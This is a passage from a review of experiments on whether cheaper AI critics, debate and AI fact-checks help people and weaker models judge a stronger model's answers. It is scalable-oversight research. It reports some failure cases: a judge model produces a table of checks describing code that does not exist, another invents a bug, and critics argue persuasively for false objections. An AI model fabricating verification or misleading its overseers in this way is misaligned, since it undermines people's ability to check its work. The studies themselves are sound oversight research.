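where p is the critic's precision. This gives a minimum of about 40%. CriticGPT's objections to "flawless" answers held up only about a quarter of the time, so people this easily persuaded would have been better off without them. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4o had three rounds in which to persuade people and was attacking their own opinion. Someone who reads a short comment on a chatbot's answer might find it easier to ignore.

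Carro, Mester and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Participants were again non-experts, and about half of them started with a false belief. Debate raised the share of correct verdicts from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

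The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, and the people who read debates started below that, so about half of their improvement only brought them up to the level of guessing. Their final score corresponds to 53 right verdicts out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing. In another part of the experiment, people discussed the question with each other after reading a debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

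Carro and colleagues also had eight language models judge the debates. When the models weren't told what to believe beforehand, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate, rising from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many oversight studies use a weak model in place of a person because it is cheaper, but these results suggest that such a model can respond quite differently to the same arguments than a person would.

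### When the answerer is usually right

The advisers in these experiments were right only half the time by design, so trusting them was a bad strategy, though trusting a real chatbot is often sensible. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore ran two experiments in which the answers were right 75% of the time and participants knew that the model was usually right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online discussed four two-choice questions with an OpenAI model. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Half of the participants first read a model's arguments for both possible answers, which is much like adding an equally strong critic that always objects. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the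 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave.

However, the group that had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss on the questions it got right. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, the objections helped people catch errors, but the overall score improved too little for the experiment to detect because only a quarter of the answers were wrong.

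The second experiment used more committed participants. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, again written by GPT-4, that they could research to check the answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, they could look up what the key words meant.

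The list didn't help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The disadvantage disappeared in the second group, which got clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for almost every right answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert anywhere useful, so a better critic might have produced a better list. The participants' own research also tended to make them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

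Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result shows that any test of a critic should include a group that only searches the web.

### A second opinion

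A second model, or the same model asked again, can also offer a different answer instead of a criticism. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini on the questions where its confidence was lowest, in fields ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% that GPT-5-mini scored alone.

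Most of this gain came from people adopting correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions that GPT-5-mini got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. In earlier experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, several kinds of help that included the AI's verdict made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

Two arguments may have worked better in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues because each question had only two possible answers. If the model's answer is wrong, any argument for the other one supports the truth. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have many possible answers, so a critic that proposes its own may leave the user choosing between two wrong ones.

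A critic can also affect users' trust by agreeing with an answer. According to *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people treat agreement among several AI agents as a quick reason to trust them, especially on factual questions. Because models share many of their errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated. A cheaper critic that agrees with a wrong answer could therefore make the user more confident without giving them any better reason to be.

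### Paid raters and ordinary users

In both OpenAI studies, the critic was about as strong as the model whose answers it critiqued. A cheaper critic would probably catch fewer of a strong model's errors, so it would help people less.

Both studies also used contractors who were paid to list every flaw, so they would keep searching after reading the last critique. A user may take a short list of critiques, or none, as a sign that the rest of the answer is fine. A user who believes a false critique may also reject a correct answer, while a contractor who reports a false flaw loses little. These differences suggest that users would benefit less than the contractors did, though some users might benefit more because they would not have checked the answer at all without a critic.

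A direct test would need ordinary users, a good answerer and a cheaper critic, and it would have to be large. If a critic raised the share of errors that users catch from 27% to 45%, as in the experiment with misleading summaries, researchers would need about 110 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With an answerer that is wrong 5% of the time, each group would have to judge about 2,200 answers. Researchers can reduce that number by planting errors or choosing questions that the model often gets wrong, but people who keep seeing wrong answers probably become more suspicious than people whose chatbot is nearly always right.

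## Do people check the critic or defer to it?

People who check a critic's comments will follow the valid ones more often than the mistaken ones, while people who defer will follow both equally often. In the debate experiment about COVID-19, participants did something in between, following about three quarters of the valid objections and half of the false ones. A weak critic will also approve many wrong answers, and people may defer to its approval too.

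### When an AI check approves wrong answers

In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, people who read an AI's check of each answer caught about 40% of the wrong ones. People who read the source article instead caught about 74%.

The 162 participants were members of the American public. Each judged 15 answers about three popular-science articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, though plausible. One article described how researchers in Scotland tried to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, by leaving out food for the predators that raid its nests. The right answer was that this had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%, and the wrong one was that breeding success had risen by 35%.

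Each participant had one kind of help. One group could read and search the whole article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and answer. The third read an explanation from an AI and was told in the instructions that "a different AI will check the answer".

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
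| Right verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Seconds per correct verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI that answered (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the help provided (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The derived rows follow from the shares of answers accepted and of right verdicts. Let a be the share of right answers that people accepted and c the share of wrong answers that they caught. Since 30% of the answers were wrong,

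right verdicts = 0.7a + 0.3c

answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)

The share of right verdicts minus the share of answers accepted equals 0.3(2c − 1), where c is the share of wrong answers that people rejected. For the AI check, the difference is 80.8% − 86.5% = −5.7%, so c is about 40%. The study's separate analysis of the wrong answers fits these estimates. On those answers, the group with the AI check did about 1.2 standard deviations worse than the article group and about 1.8 worse than the passages group.

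The overall share of correct verdicts did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with the AI check missed many errors but rejected almost no correct answers. They were also as confident in their verdicts as everyone else.

A better measure of checking is how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones. The gap was about 65 percentage points with either the whole article or the passages, and about 39 with the AI check. People who saw the passages were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who had the whole article. They caught more errors only because they were more suspicious of every answer, and they also rejected about one right answer in six.

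If a better answerer were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved in the same way, those with the AI check would accept about 30 of every 50 wrong answers, compared with 13 for those with the article and 10 for those with the passages. The AI check would still give the highest overall accuracy, with about 95% of verdicts right, compared with 90% for the article and 84% for the passages. A user who accepted every answer would also be right 95% of the time.

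### What the CSIRO experiment can show about critics

The main limitation is that Irons and colleagues instructed the AI check to justify why each answer was appropriate, not to look for errors. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a critic wrongly approves an answer, but not what happens when it wrongly objects to one. A critic told to find faults would also have approved fewer wrong answers. The check came from GPT-OSS:20B, a small open model with 20 billion parameters, which had also written the answers, including the deliberately wrong ones. It was therefore neither a weaker critic nor the "different AI" that participants expected.

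The model sometimes didn't follow its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and Irons and colleagues left these explanations in. Participants may have caught some of the 40% of wrong answers just by agreeing with these explanations. If the model had objected to 40% of the wrong answers and approved the rest, participants could have reached the same catch rate by always agreeing with it.

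People with the AI check also didn't have the article, so they could only look for contradictions in the explanation or rely on what they already knew. The fall from 74% to 40% therefore combines the effect of the approval with the loss of the article. This 34-point fall is larger than the 25 points assumed earlier for s, the drop in users' own error-catching when a critic finds nothing. The drop is probably smaller for users who can still open the source, and for a critic that only reports finding no errors, without arguing for the answer.

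Participants had read the explanations, so simple carelessness does not explain the result. The analysis excluded any article for which a participant had opened the help for fewer than four of the five answers. But participants had little at stake, earning $12 an hour for a task that took about 17 minutes. A professional responsible for the data might check more carefully.

The type of answer mattered too. For short facts, such as the location of a study, the groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people were significantly less accurate with the AI check than with the article, and they accepted many more answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may take the easy option when checking is hard. They had not planned this comparison, but the result is discouraging for the use of AI critics, because users most need help with long answers.

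### Trust in the answerer rises

The AI check increased people's trust in the AI that had written the answers, but they trusted the check itself no more than other groups trusted the article or the passages. Participants who trusted the answering AI more also accepted more of its answers (correlation 0.57). Their trust in the help they had received was almost unrelated to how many answers they accepted (correlation 0.06).

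A developer who asked users whether they trusted the critic could therefore miss its effect. Most would give the critic an ordinary rating, but their trust in the answering AI would change. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers because of the explanations, concluded that the answering AI was accurate, and then checked its next answers less closely. The experiment measured trust only at the end, so it can't confirm this order of events. If Irons and colleagues are right, a critic's approval of some answers could also make users less careful with answers it never reviewed.

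### Earlier experiments with AI fact-checks

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either a language model's explanation or passages from a search engine. Workers relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that an explanation may not reliably replace reading the passages, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. Models have become much more accurate since then, so users will see fewer wrong explanations, but the CSIRO results suggest that people still have trouble recognizing them.

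*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the error rate among the answers people believed. People believed more of an AI's answers when they could read its reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. The error rate among believed answers was lowest when people read points both for and against the answer. In the CSIRO experiment, the same measure comes to about 21% with the AI check, 11% with the article and 9% with the passages. A dataset filtered with the AI check would therefore contain about twice as many errors per accepted answer as one filtered with the article.

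Researchers have studied false objections less. The nearest evidence comes from *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a randomized experiment in which people rated political headlines with or without a language model's fact-checks. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but the fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly labeled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less, even though they had their own political knowledge to draw on.

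The fact-checks also did harm when the model said it was unsure about a false headline, because people then believed the headline more than they would have without the fact-check. They may have expected a fact-checker to object to anything false, and so taken its uncertainty as a sign that the headline was probably true. A weak critic that says it cannot tell whether an answer is correct could likewise make users trust a wrong answer more.

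Some participants could choose whether to see the fact-checks. Those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines but no more likely to believe true ones. People who seek out fact-checks may differ from those who don't, so the fact-checks may not have caused the difference in belief. But many AI critics are also optional, and the people who switch them on may not be the ones who use them best.

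### What people look at when they judge a comment

In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received AI suggestions for improving their proposals, and some of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. A flawed suggestion is close to a critic's objection to sound work, except that the students had written the work themselves. Some students had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each suggestion. When they accepted a flawed one, they most often gave a brief, vague reason, such as a general benefit, without saying why it suited their proposal. Sometimes they repeated the AI's argument.

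Students who rejected a suggestion because it rested on a bad inference usually identified the faulty logic. They paid less attention to whether the facts were true when the AI had made something up. This is a problem for anyone reading a weak critic's comments, since many of its false objections may be logical. The false objection to the tenant's answer, for example, was wrong only about the number of days in February.

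People may also give too little weight to a second opinion. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers and tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Chatbot users are in a similar position because they read the answer before the critic's correction. It is reasonable to prefer the first suggestion if the model lists its best guess first, and to favor a strong answerer over a weak critic, but users may do so without ever considering the correction on its merits.

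The participants in that experiment had experience evaluating AI and could search the web. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people one specific idea to look for in a long text. A nearly correct answer could also help because it was easy to fix. On tedious tasks, people were more likely to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. The same people may therefore check one answer and defer on the next, depending on how much work checking takes.

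People also defer for reasons other than haste. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggested labels adopted many of them, although they spent longer on each excerpt than people without suggestions. They probably spent some of the extra time answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. The themes were a matter of interpretation, so adopting a suggestion was not necessarily a mistake.

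Schroeder and colleagues found that the model scored significantly better against labels people had chosen after seeing its suggestions than against labels from people who had worked alone. A developer who measures a critic's precision by asking users which objections were valid faces the same problem, because users who defer to the critic will confirm false objections. A fair measurement needs reviewers who judge the answer before they see the critique.

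### Claims to verify and testimony to accept

None of these experiments could show what people did between reading a comment and reaching a verdict. When a language model is the judge, its written reasoning shows whether it tested the critic's claim. But Carro and colleagues found that weak models can react quite differently to the same arguments, so models are an imperfect substitute for people.

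*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* paired five strong models with weaker judges. The strong model answered a programming problem or a colored-grid logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, it also judged answers after reading only the answerer's defense of its answer.

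The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights a judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally. A judge that accepts every answer scores at most 50, however good the answerer is. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Answerer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic |
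|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic produced large gains for three of the five judges and no significant change for the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Flash, acceptances of wrong answers fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts, and rejections of correct answers fell from 0.8% to zero.

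The judges that benefited from the critic treated its objection as a claim to verify. The others summarized the objection and weighed it against what the answerer had said, often without looking at the code. The gpt-oss judge's own checking fell from 82% to 31% once it had a critic's comments to read. Another model, Claude Opus, classified the judges' reasoning, and no one has compared its labels with a person's, but small labeling errors couldn't explain a drop that large.

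One of the successes involved a program that was supposed to build a tree, a branching structure with a single root at the top. Each node has a subtree, made up of itself and everything below it. The program received the number of nodes, n, and a target, s, and had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. It rejected targets below n, which was too lenient. The root's subtree always contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible total is

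n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

With three nodes, the total is at least 5, but the program would accept a target of 3.

Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no errors, and approved the program. These cases were unlikely to expose the mistake. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, traced what the program would do with n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. The judge only had to check one bound and work through one small example. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, it didn't have to become an expert programmer.

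In another case, the gpt-oss judge rejected a valid objection. The program had to count blocked points on a grid for a given n. It set m to 1, doubled m while m was less than n, and then printed 4 × m. If n is 0, m is never doubled and the program prints 4, but the correct answer is 1. The critic pointed out that the program fails for n = 0. The judge replied with a table of checks that listed a special rule for n = 0 and an output of 1, but the code had no such rule. The judge's verdict, with 99% confidence, was that the critic was wrong and the program was correct.

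The critic also made a mistake when it said the program would print 0 and not 4. A person who ran the program would have seen that the critic was wrong about the output but right that the program failed. Someone who checked only whether the critic's statement was accurate might have dismissed a valid objection. The table of checks is also a reason for care in measuring checking, because the judge appeared to be verifying the code while describing a program that didn't exist.

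Checking matters just as much when the objection is false. In another programming problem, a critic worked through a correct program by hand but forgot a step that lowered a counter at the end of each round, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of the right answer, 3. When the answerer pointed out the step it had missed, the critic repeated the faulty calculation. The critic's account would look convincing to a reader, but anyone who ran the program on the example would see it print 3.

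Telling a judge to be suspicious doesn't make it able to check an answer. The judges' original instructions told them to distrust the answerer's defense and test the code themselves. One judge then invented a bug in a correct program, although both the answerer and the critic had said the program was right. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score without a critic rose by about 8 points, which cut the critic's measured benefit from 14.0 points to 7.3. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software couldn't read.

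### The critic has to beat the user

In these experiments, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being better at solving the problems was not enough. The gpt-oss critic solved 68% of the programming problems alone and its judge solved 59%, but the judge had little to gain from the critic's opinion because it could already assess the answers about as well as the critic.

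When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge of the same answers and critiques, the critic's benefit shrank from 14 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge scored about 11 points higher without the critic but hardly any higher with it. Simplifying the instructions as well reduced the benefit to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

For a person using a chatbot, this means the critic has to judge the answer better than the user would, but not better than the model that wrote it. A cheap model could therefore be a useful critic of a much stronger one if it knows more about the subject than the user does, so the same critic might help a novice but not an expert.

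However, these experiments don't show that a weaker critic can do this, because every critic was as strong as the answerer and solved more problems than the judge. The experiments also covered only five pairs. In the two pairs where the critic failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less when it had a critic, so the results can't show which problem mattered more.

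They also don't show that checking was necessary in the successful cases. With the critic's help, those three judges scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so they could have done about as well by adopting its verdict every time. Deferring works less well with a weaker critic. The Qwen3.5-122B critic disagreed with about 5% of right answers, and 85% of its disagreements were correct. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B critic, which reviewed its own model's answers to the same kind of programming problems, disagreed with about 16% of right answers, and only 67% of its disagreements were correct. Users of the smaller critic therefore have more to gain from checking its verdicts.

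Whether the critic is better than the user also depends on the measure. In the earlier example, where 5% of answers are wrong, the critic's verdicts score 64 on macro-F1 and those of a user who accepts every answer score 49, yet the user gets more verdicts right. Macro-F1 gives the few wrong answers as much weight as the many right ones, which makes sense for someone who mainly wants to avoid serious errors. Someone who cares equally about every verdict should not defer to this critic, even though it is far better than they are at finding errors.

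The debate format was unnecessary for the three judges that gained. Letting the answerer and critic reply to each other made no significant difference, and the judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time when they read only the critic's first comment instead of the full debate. This is encouraging for chatbot users, who usually get a single comment. Extra argument on its own didn't help either. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge read two independent answers, each with its own defense, its score rose by a statistically insignificant 2 points, and the Qwen3-4B judge did significantly worse.

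Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, to see whether the critic judges them better than the judge does alone and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. When the judges are people, the test would need to include both false objections and mistaken approvals, because someone who questions every objection may still accept every "no errors found".

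The two requirements are hard to meet together. The less users know, the more likely a cheap critic is to catch errors they would miss, but the harder its objections are for them to check. An expert can check almost any objection but may already have noticed the error. A weak critic is therefore most useful for errors that are hard to notice and easy to confirm. In the tenant's question, for example, a tenant who had never thought of the leap year could confirm it with a calendar. A patient may have no way to test a critic's objection that two medicines interact dangerously, and can only defer to it, ignore it, or ask a pharmacist.

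## What to show the user, and what a cheap critic is worth

An interface can show a critic's verdict, reasons and sources separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed people different parts of the same AI fact-check. People did best when they saw the sources without the AI's conclusions.

The task was to decide whether a sentence was accurate. The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on people's fact-checks. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted the results word for word, explained how the quotations bore on each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence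 was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

These 280 sentences are the closest test of an assistant that is weaker than its user. But the checker could search the web and was probably better at judging these sentences than the chatbot that wrote them, so this is not a test of a weaker critic in the sense used here.

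### Nine ways to show the same check

Ten groups of about 70 people then judged the less certain sentences, and nine of the groups had some form of help. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the group without help.

| What people saw | When the checker was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
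| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% | 73.3% (higher) |
| Quotations and explanation, no verdict (two versions) | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
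| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower, derived) | 69.8% |
| All of these and a confidence score | 84% (higher) | Lower | No clear change |
| Two full checks, arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The fullest displays helped most when the checker was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out. Quotations also helped when the checker was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that a checker can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the final verdict, so they could not tell how often this happened.

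Unsorted search results did not help, which suggests that much of the benefit came from choosing the right quotations. A cheap model would also have to choose them well, and these experiments don't show whether it can.

The best display also depends on how often the checker is right. Suppose people always react as they did here, and the checker is right on a share p of sentences. Showing quotations, explanation and verdict changes accuracy by

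14.7·p − 16.5·(1 − p)

percentage points, and showing only search results and quotations changes it by

8.0·p + 2.5·(1 − p)

The fuller display is better only if p is above about 74%. The experiments also suggest this, since some fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the checker was more confident. In the earlier example of a weak critic reviewing a good answerer, only 24% of objections were valid. If people react to those objections in roughly the same way, the interface should show that critic's evidence but not its opinion.

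### Practice removed the benefit

The team also had the checker decide the sentences it was confident about and people decide the other 280 by majority vote. Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% for the checker alone to 89.3% with unassisted people, and to 91.3% when people saw search results and quotations.

Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because the people with quotations did the task later and many had done it before. In a third round, unassisted people were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 hard sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the confidence score, lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Dividing the work now gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with quotations.

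Most chatbot users have not spent hours checking facts, so they are more like the people in the earlier rounds, who gained from the quotations. But they may have less patience, and every form of help made people slower, with search results and quotations among the slowest to use. People also relied too much on the help. A wrong explanation and verdict misled even those who could earn double pay for getting at least 80% of their own verdicts right.

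### Marking part of the answer

Marking a passage instead of writing a comment would let a critic show users where to look without giving them an argument to believe. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with 47 trained tutors and 48 other people. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from GPT-4, whose verdicts were right 80% of the time.

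Written explanations made people more likely to follow GPT-4, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting had no clear effect in either case, and neither kind of help improved accuracy. The highlights marked the parts that GPT-4 labeled as good praise, so the study doesn't show what happens when a critic marks a doubtful passage.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no indication of the model's uncertainty. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or colored shading behind the more uncertain words.

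The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram didn't, but it led people to do fewer web searches and follow fewer links. No display reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

Readers may assume that someone has checked the unmarked words, a concern *SpanUQ* (2026) raises about its own method of highlighting uncertain passages. Methods that look for disagreement among a model's answers also miss errors the model repeats every time. If a model always assumes that February has 28 days, these methods wouldn't mark that number in the tenant's answer. A critic from another developer might mark it, but neither experiment tested marks from a second model.

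### Asking users to think first

Software could also hide the critique until users have decided for themselves. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that deciding before seeing an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) review the same work and note that people often found the most effective measures frustrating.

Deciding first could help most when the critic finds nothing, because users would already have looked for errors themselves. In the earlier example with 5% of answers wrong, the critic added 0.5 right verdicts per 1,000 answers. It would add 5.5 if users stayed just as careful when it found nothing. But if deciding first takes an extra minute per answer, those 5 additional right verdicts would take nearly 17 hours. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but few people would spend the extra minute on every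 chatbot answer.

Asking users for their own verdict first also doesn't protect them from a persuasive false objection. Everyone in the COVID-19 debate experiment gave a verdict first, and half of those who were right still gave in when the adviser argued against them.

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts that ask people to think about an AI's work before accepting it. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan. Another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts.

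The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the one without prompts. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, found that people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than people without prompts. It also ranked all four groups in the opposite order and reversed the effect of planted errors, so it may have counted mistakes as successes. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that such prompts help.

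Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that saw them did worst. A developer who chose between prompts based on users' preferences could therefore choose the wrong one.

### Both sides, or only the surest objections

In the DeepMind experiment, showing arguments for and against an answer removed over-reliance, but it also removed the benefit when the checker was right. People may have ignored the arguments, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The checker had also not learned to argue for a side. But in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, two-sided arguments seemed to help people catch wrong answers.

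Another option is to show an objection only when the critic is confident. This lowers both the catch rate and the false objection rate, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose a cutoff leaves 20 of the earlier critic's 30 valid objections and 10 of its 95 false ones. With the same assumptions about users, the critic adds 1.5 right verdicts per 1,000 answers instead of 0.5, and the user has 30 objections to read instead of 125.

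Objections below the cutoff can still be useful. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for using two cutoffs. The software accepts an answer when the cheap checker is confident it is right, rejects it when the checker is confident it is wrong, and sends everything in between to a more reliable check. The argument assumes that the checker's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

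The DeepMind team similarly used confidence to choose which sentences to send to people, sending the uncertain ones. The confidence scores were more useful for deciding who should judge a sentence than for showing to the judge. But the scores came from running the checker 50 times. At 2 cents a run, that would cost a dollar per answer, so the critic would no longer be cheap.

### What a second model adds for its price

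A cheap critic also has to be more useful than other ways of spending the same money. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) compared several ways to use a second model on about 6,700 questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. The study tested 48 pairs of open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In a review, the second model read the first one's answer and wrote the final version. The table compares each method with asking the stronger model once. Cost means the number of parameters times the number of tokens read and written.

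| Method | Relative cost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model reviews the stronger one's answer | 2.6 | −1.6 points |
| Stronger model reviews the weaker one's answer | 2.8 | −3.0 points |
| Both answer separately and a small classifier picks one | 1.9 | +1.2 points |
| Both answer separately and a third model picks one | 1.9, plus a fee of $0.04–0.21 per 1,000 questions | +4.1 points |

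A review by the weaker model made the answers significantly worse in 22 of the 48 pairs and better in 8. In 7 of those 8 pairs, the two models were within 7 points of each other in accuracy.

The relative cost of 2.6 overstates the cost of using a cheap critic. Letting both models answer cost 1.9 times as much as the stronger one alone, so the weaker model, which did the reviewing, cost about 0.9 times as much per answer on average. A review cost roughly 1.8 times as much as the reviewer's own answer, mainly because the reviewer also had to read the other model's work. At that ratio, a critic whose own answers cost a tenth as much as the stronger model's would add about 18% to the cost of an answer.

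The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. When the weaker model reviewed an answer to a question that only it could answer correctly alone, the final answer was right just 17% of the time. Reviewers usually followed the answer they were given, even when they were the stronger model. In one example, Qwen3-8B alone correctly counted 11 numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, which are the squares of the primes up to 31. When it reviewed an answer that had left out 31, it wrote down the correct limit but copied the incomplete list and answered 10.

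Zhang and Shrestha tried telling reviewer models to commit to an answer before considering the other model's, which was already in the prompt. On questions that the reviewer had got right on its own and the other model had got wrong, the reviewer kept 55% of its right answers, compared with 61% under the original instructions. To get an independent opinion, the software probably has to ask the reviewer for its answer before showing it the other model's.

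No person read these reviews. The reviewers replaced the original answer, whereas a user who sees both the answer and the critique can ignore a bad correction. Choosing between two separate answers isn't easy for a user either. The classifier was trained on questions with known answers, and a simpler rule, picking whichever answer its model was more confident in, scored 3.7 points lower than the stronger model alone.

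### Other ways to get a second opinion

A user could ask the strong model again in a new conversation and check only the answers that differ. Two attempts by the same model are equally likely to be right, so when they disagree on a question with one right answer, the first is wrong at least half the time. Disagreement therefore has a precision of at least 50% as a warning, compared with 24% for the weak critic in the earlier example. But a second attempt cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, so the catch rate depends on how many of the model's errors are of that kind.

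Experiments have given conflicting results on whether extra computing is better used for criticism or for more answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* found that critiques helped a strong model more than additional answers did. But Zhang and Shrestha cite work by Singhi and colleagues in which having a model check answers took up to eight times as much computing to do as well as choosing the most common of several answers.

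A stronger critic would catch more errors, but anyone who can afford one could ask it the question directly, and someone who already uses the strongest model available has no stronger critic to use. In the table above, having the stronger model review a weaker one's answer cost more than asking the stronger model alone and gave worse results. But Zhou and colleagues describe a case where a weak answerer with a strong checker matched a strong answerer and used fewer tokens. Their checker rejected bad answers without rewriting them, which may explain the better result.

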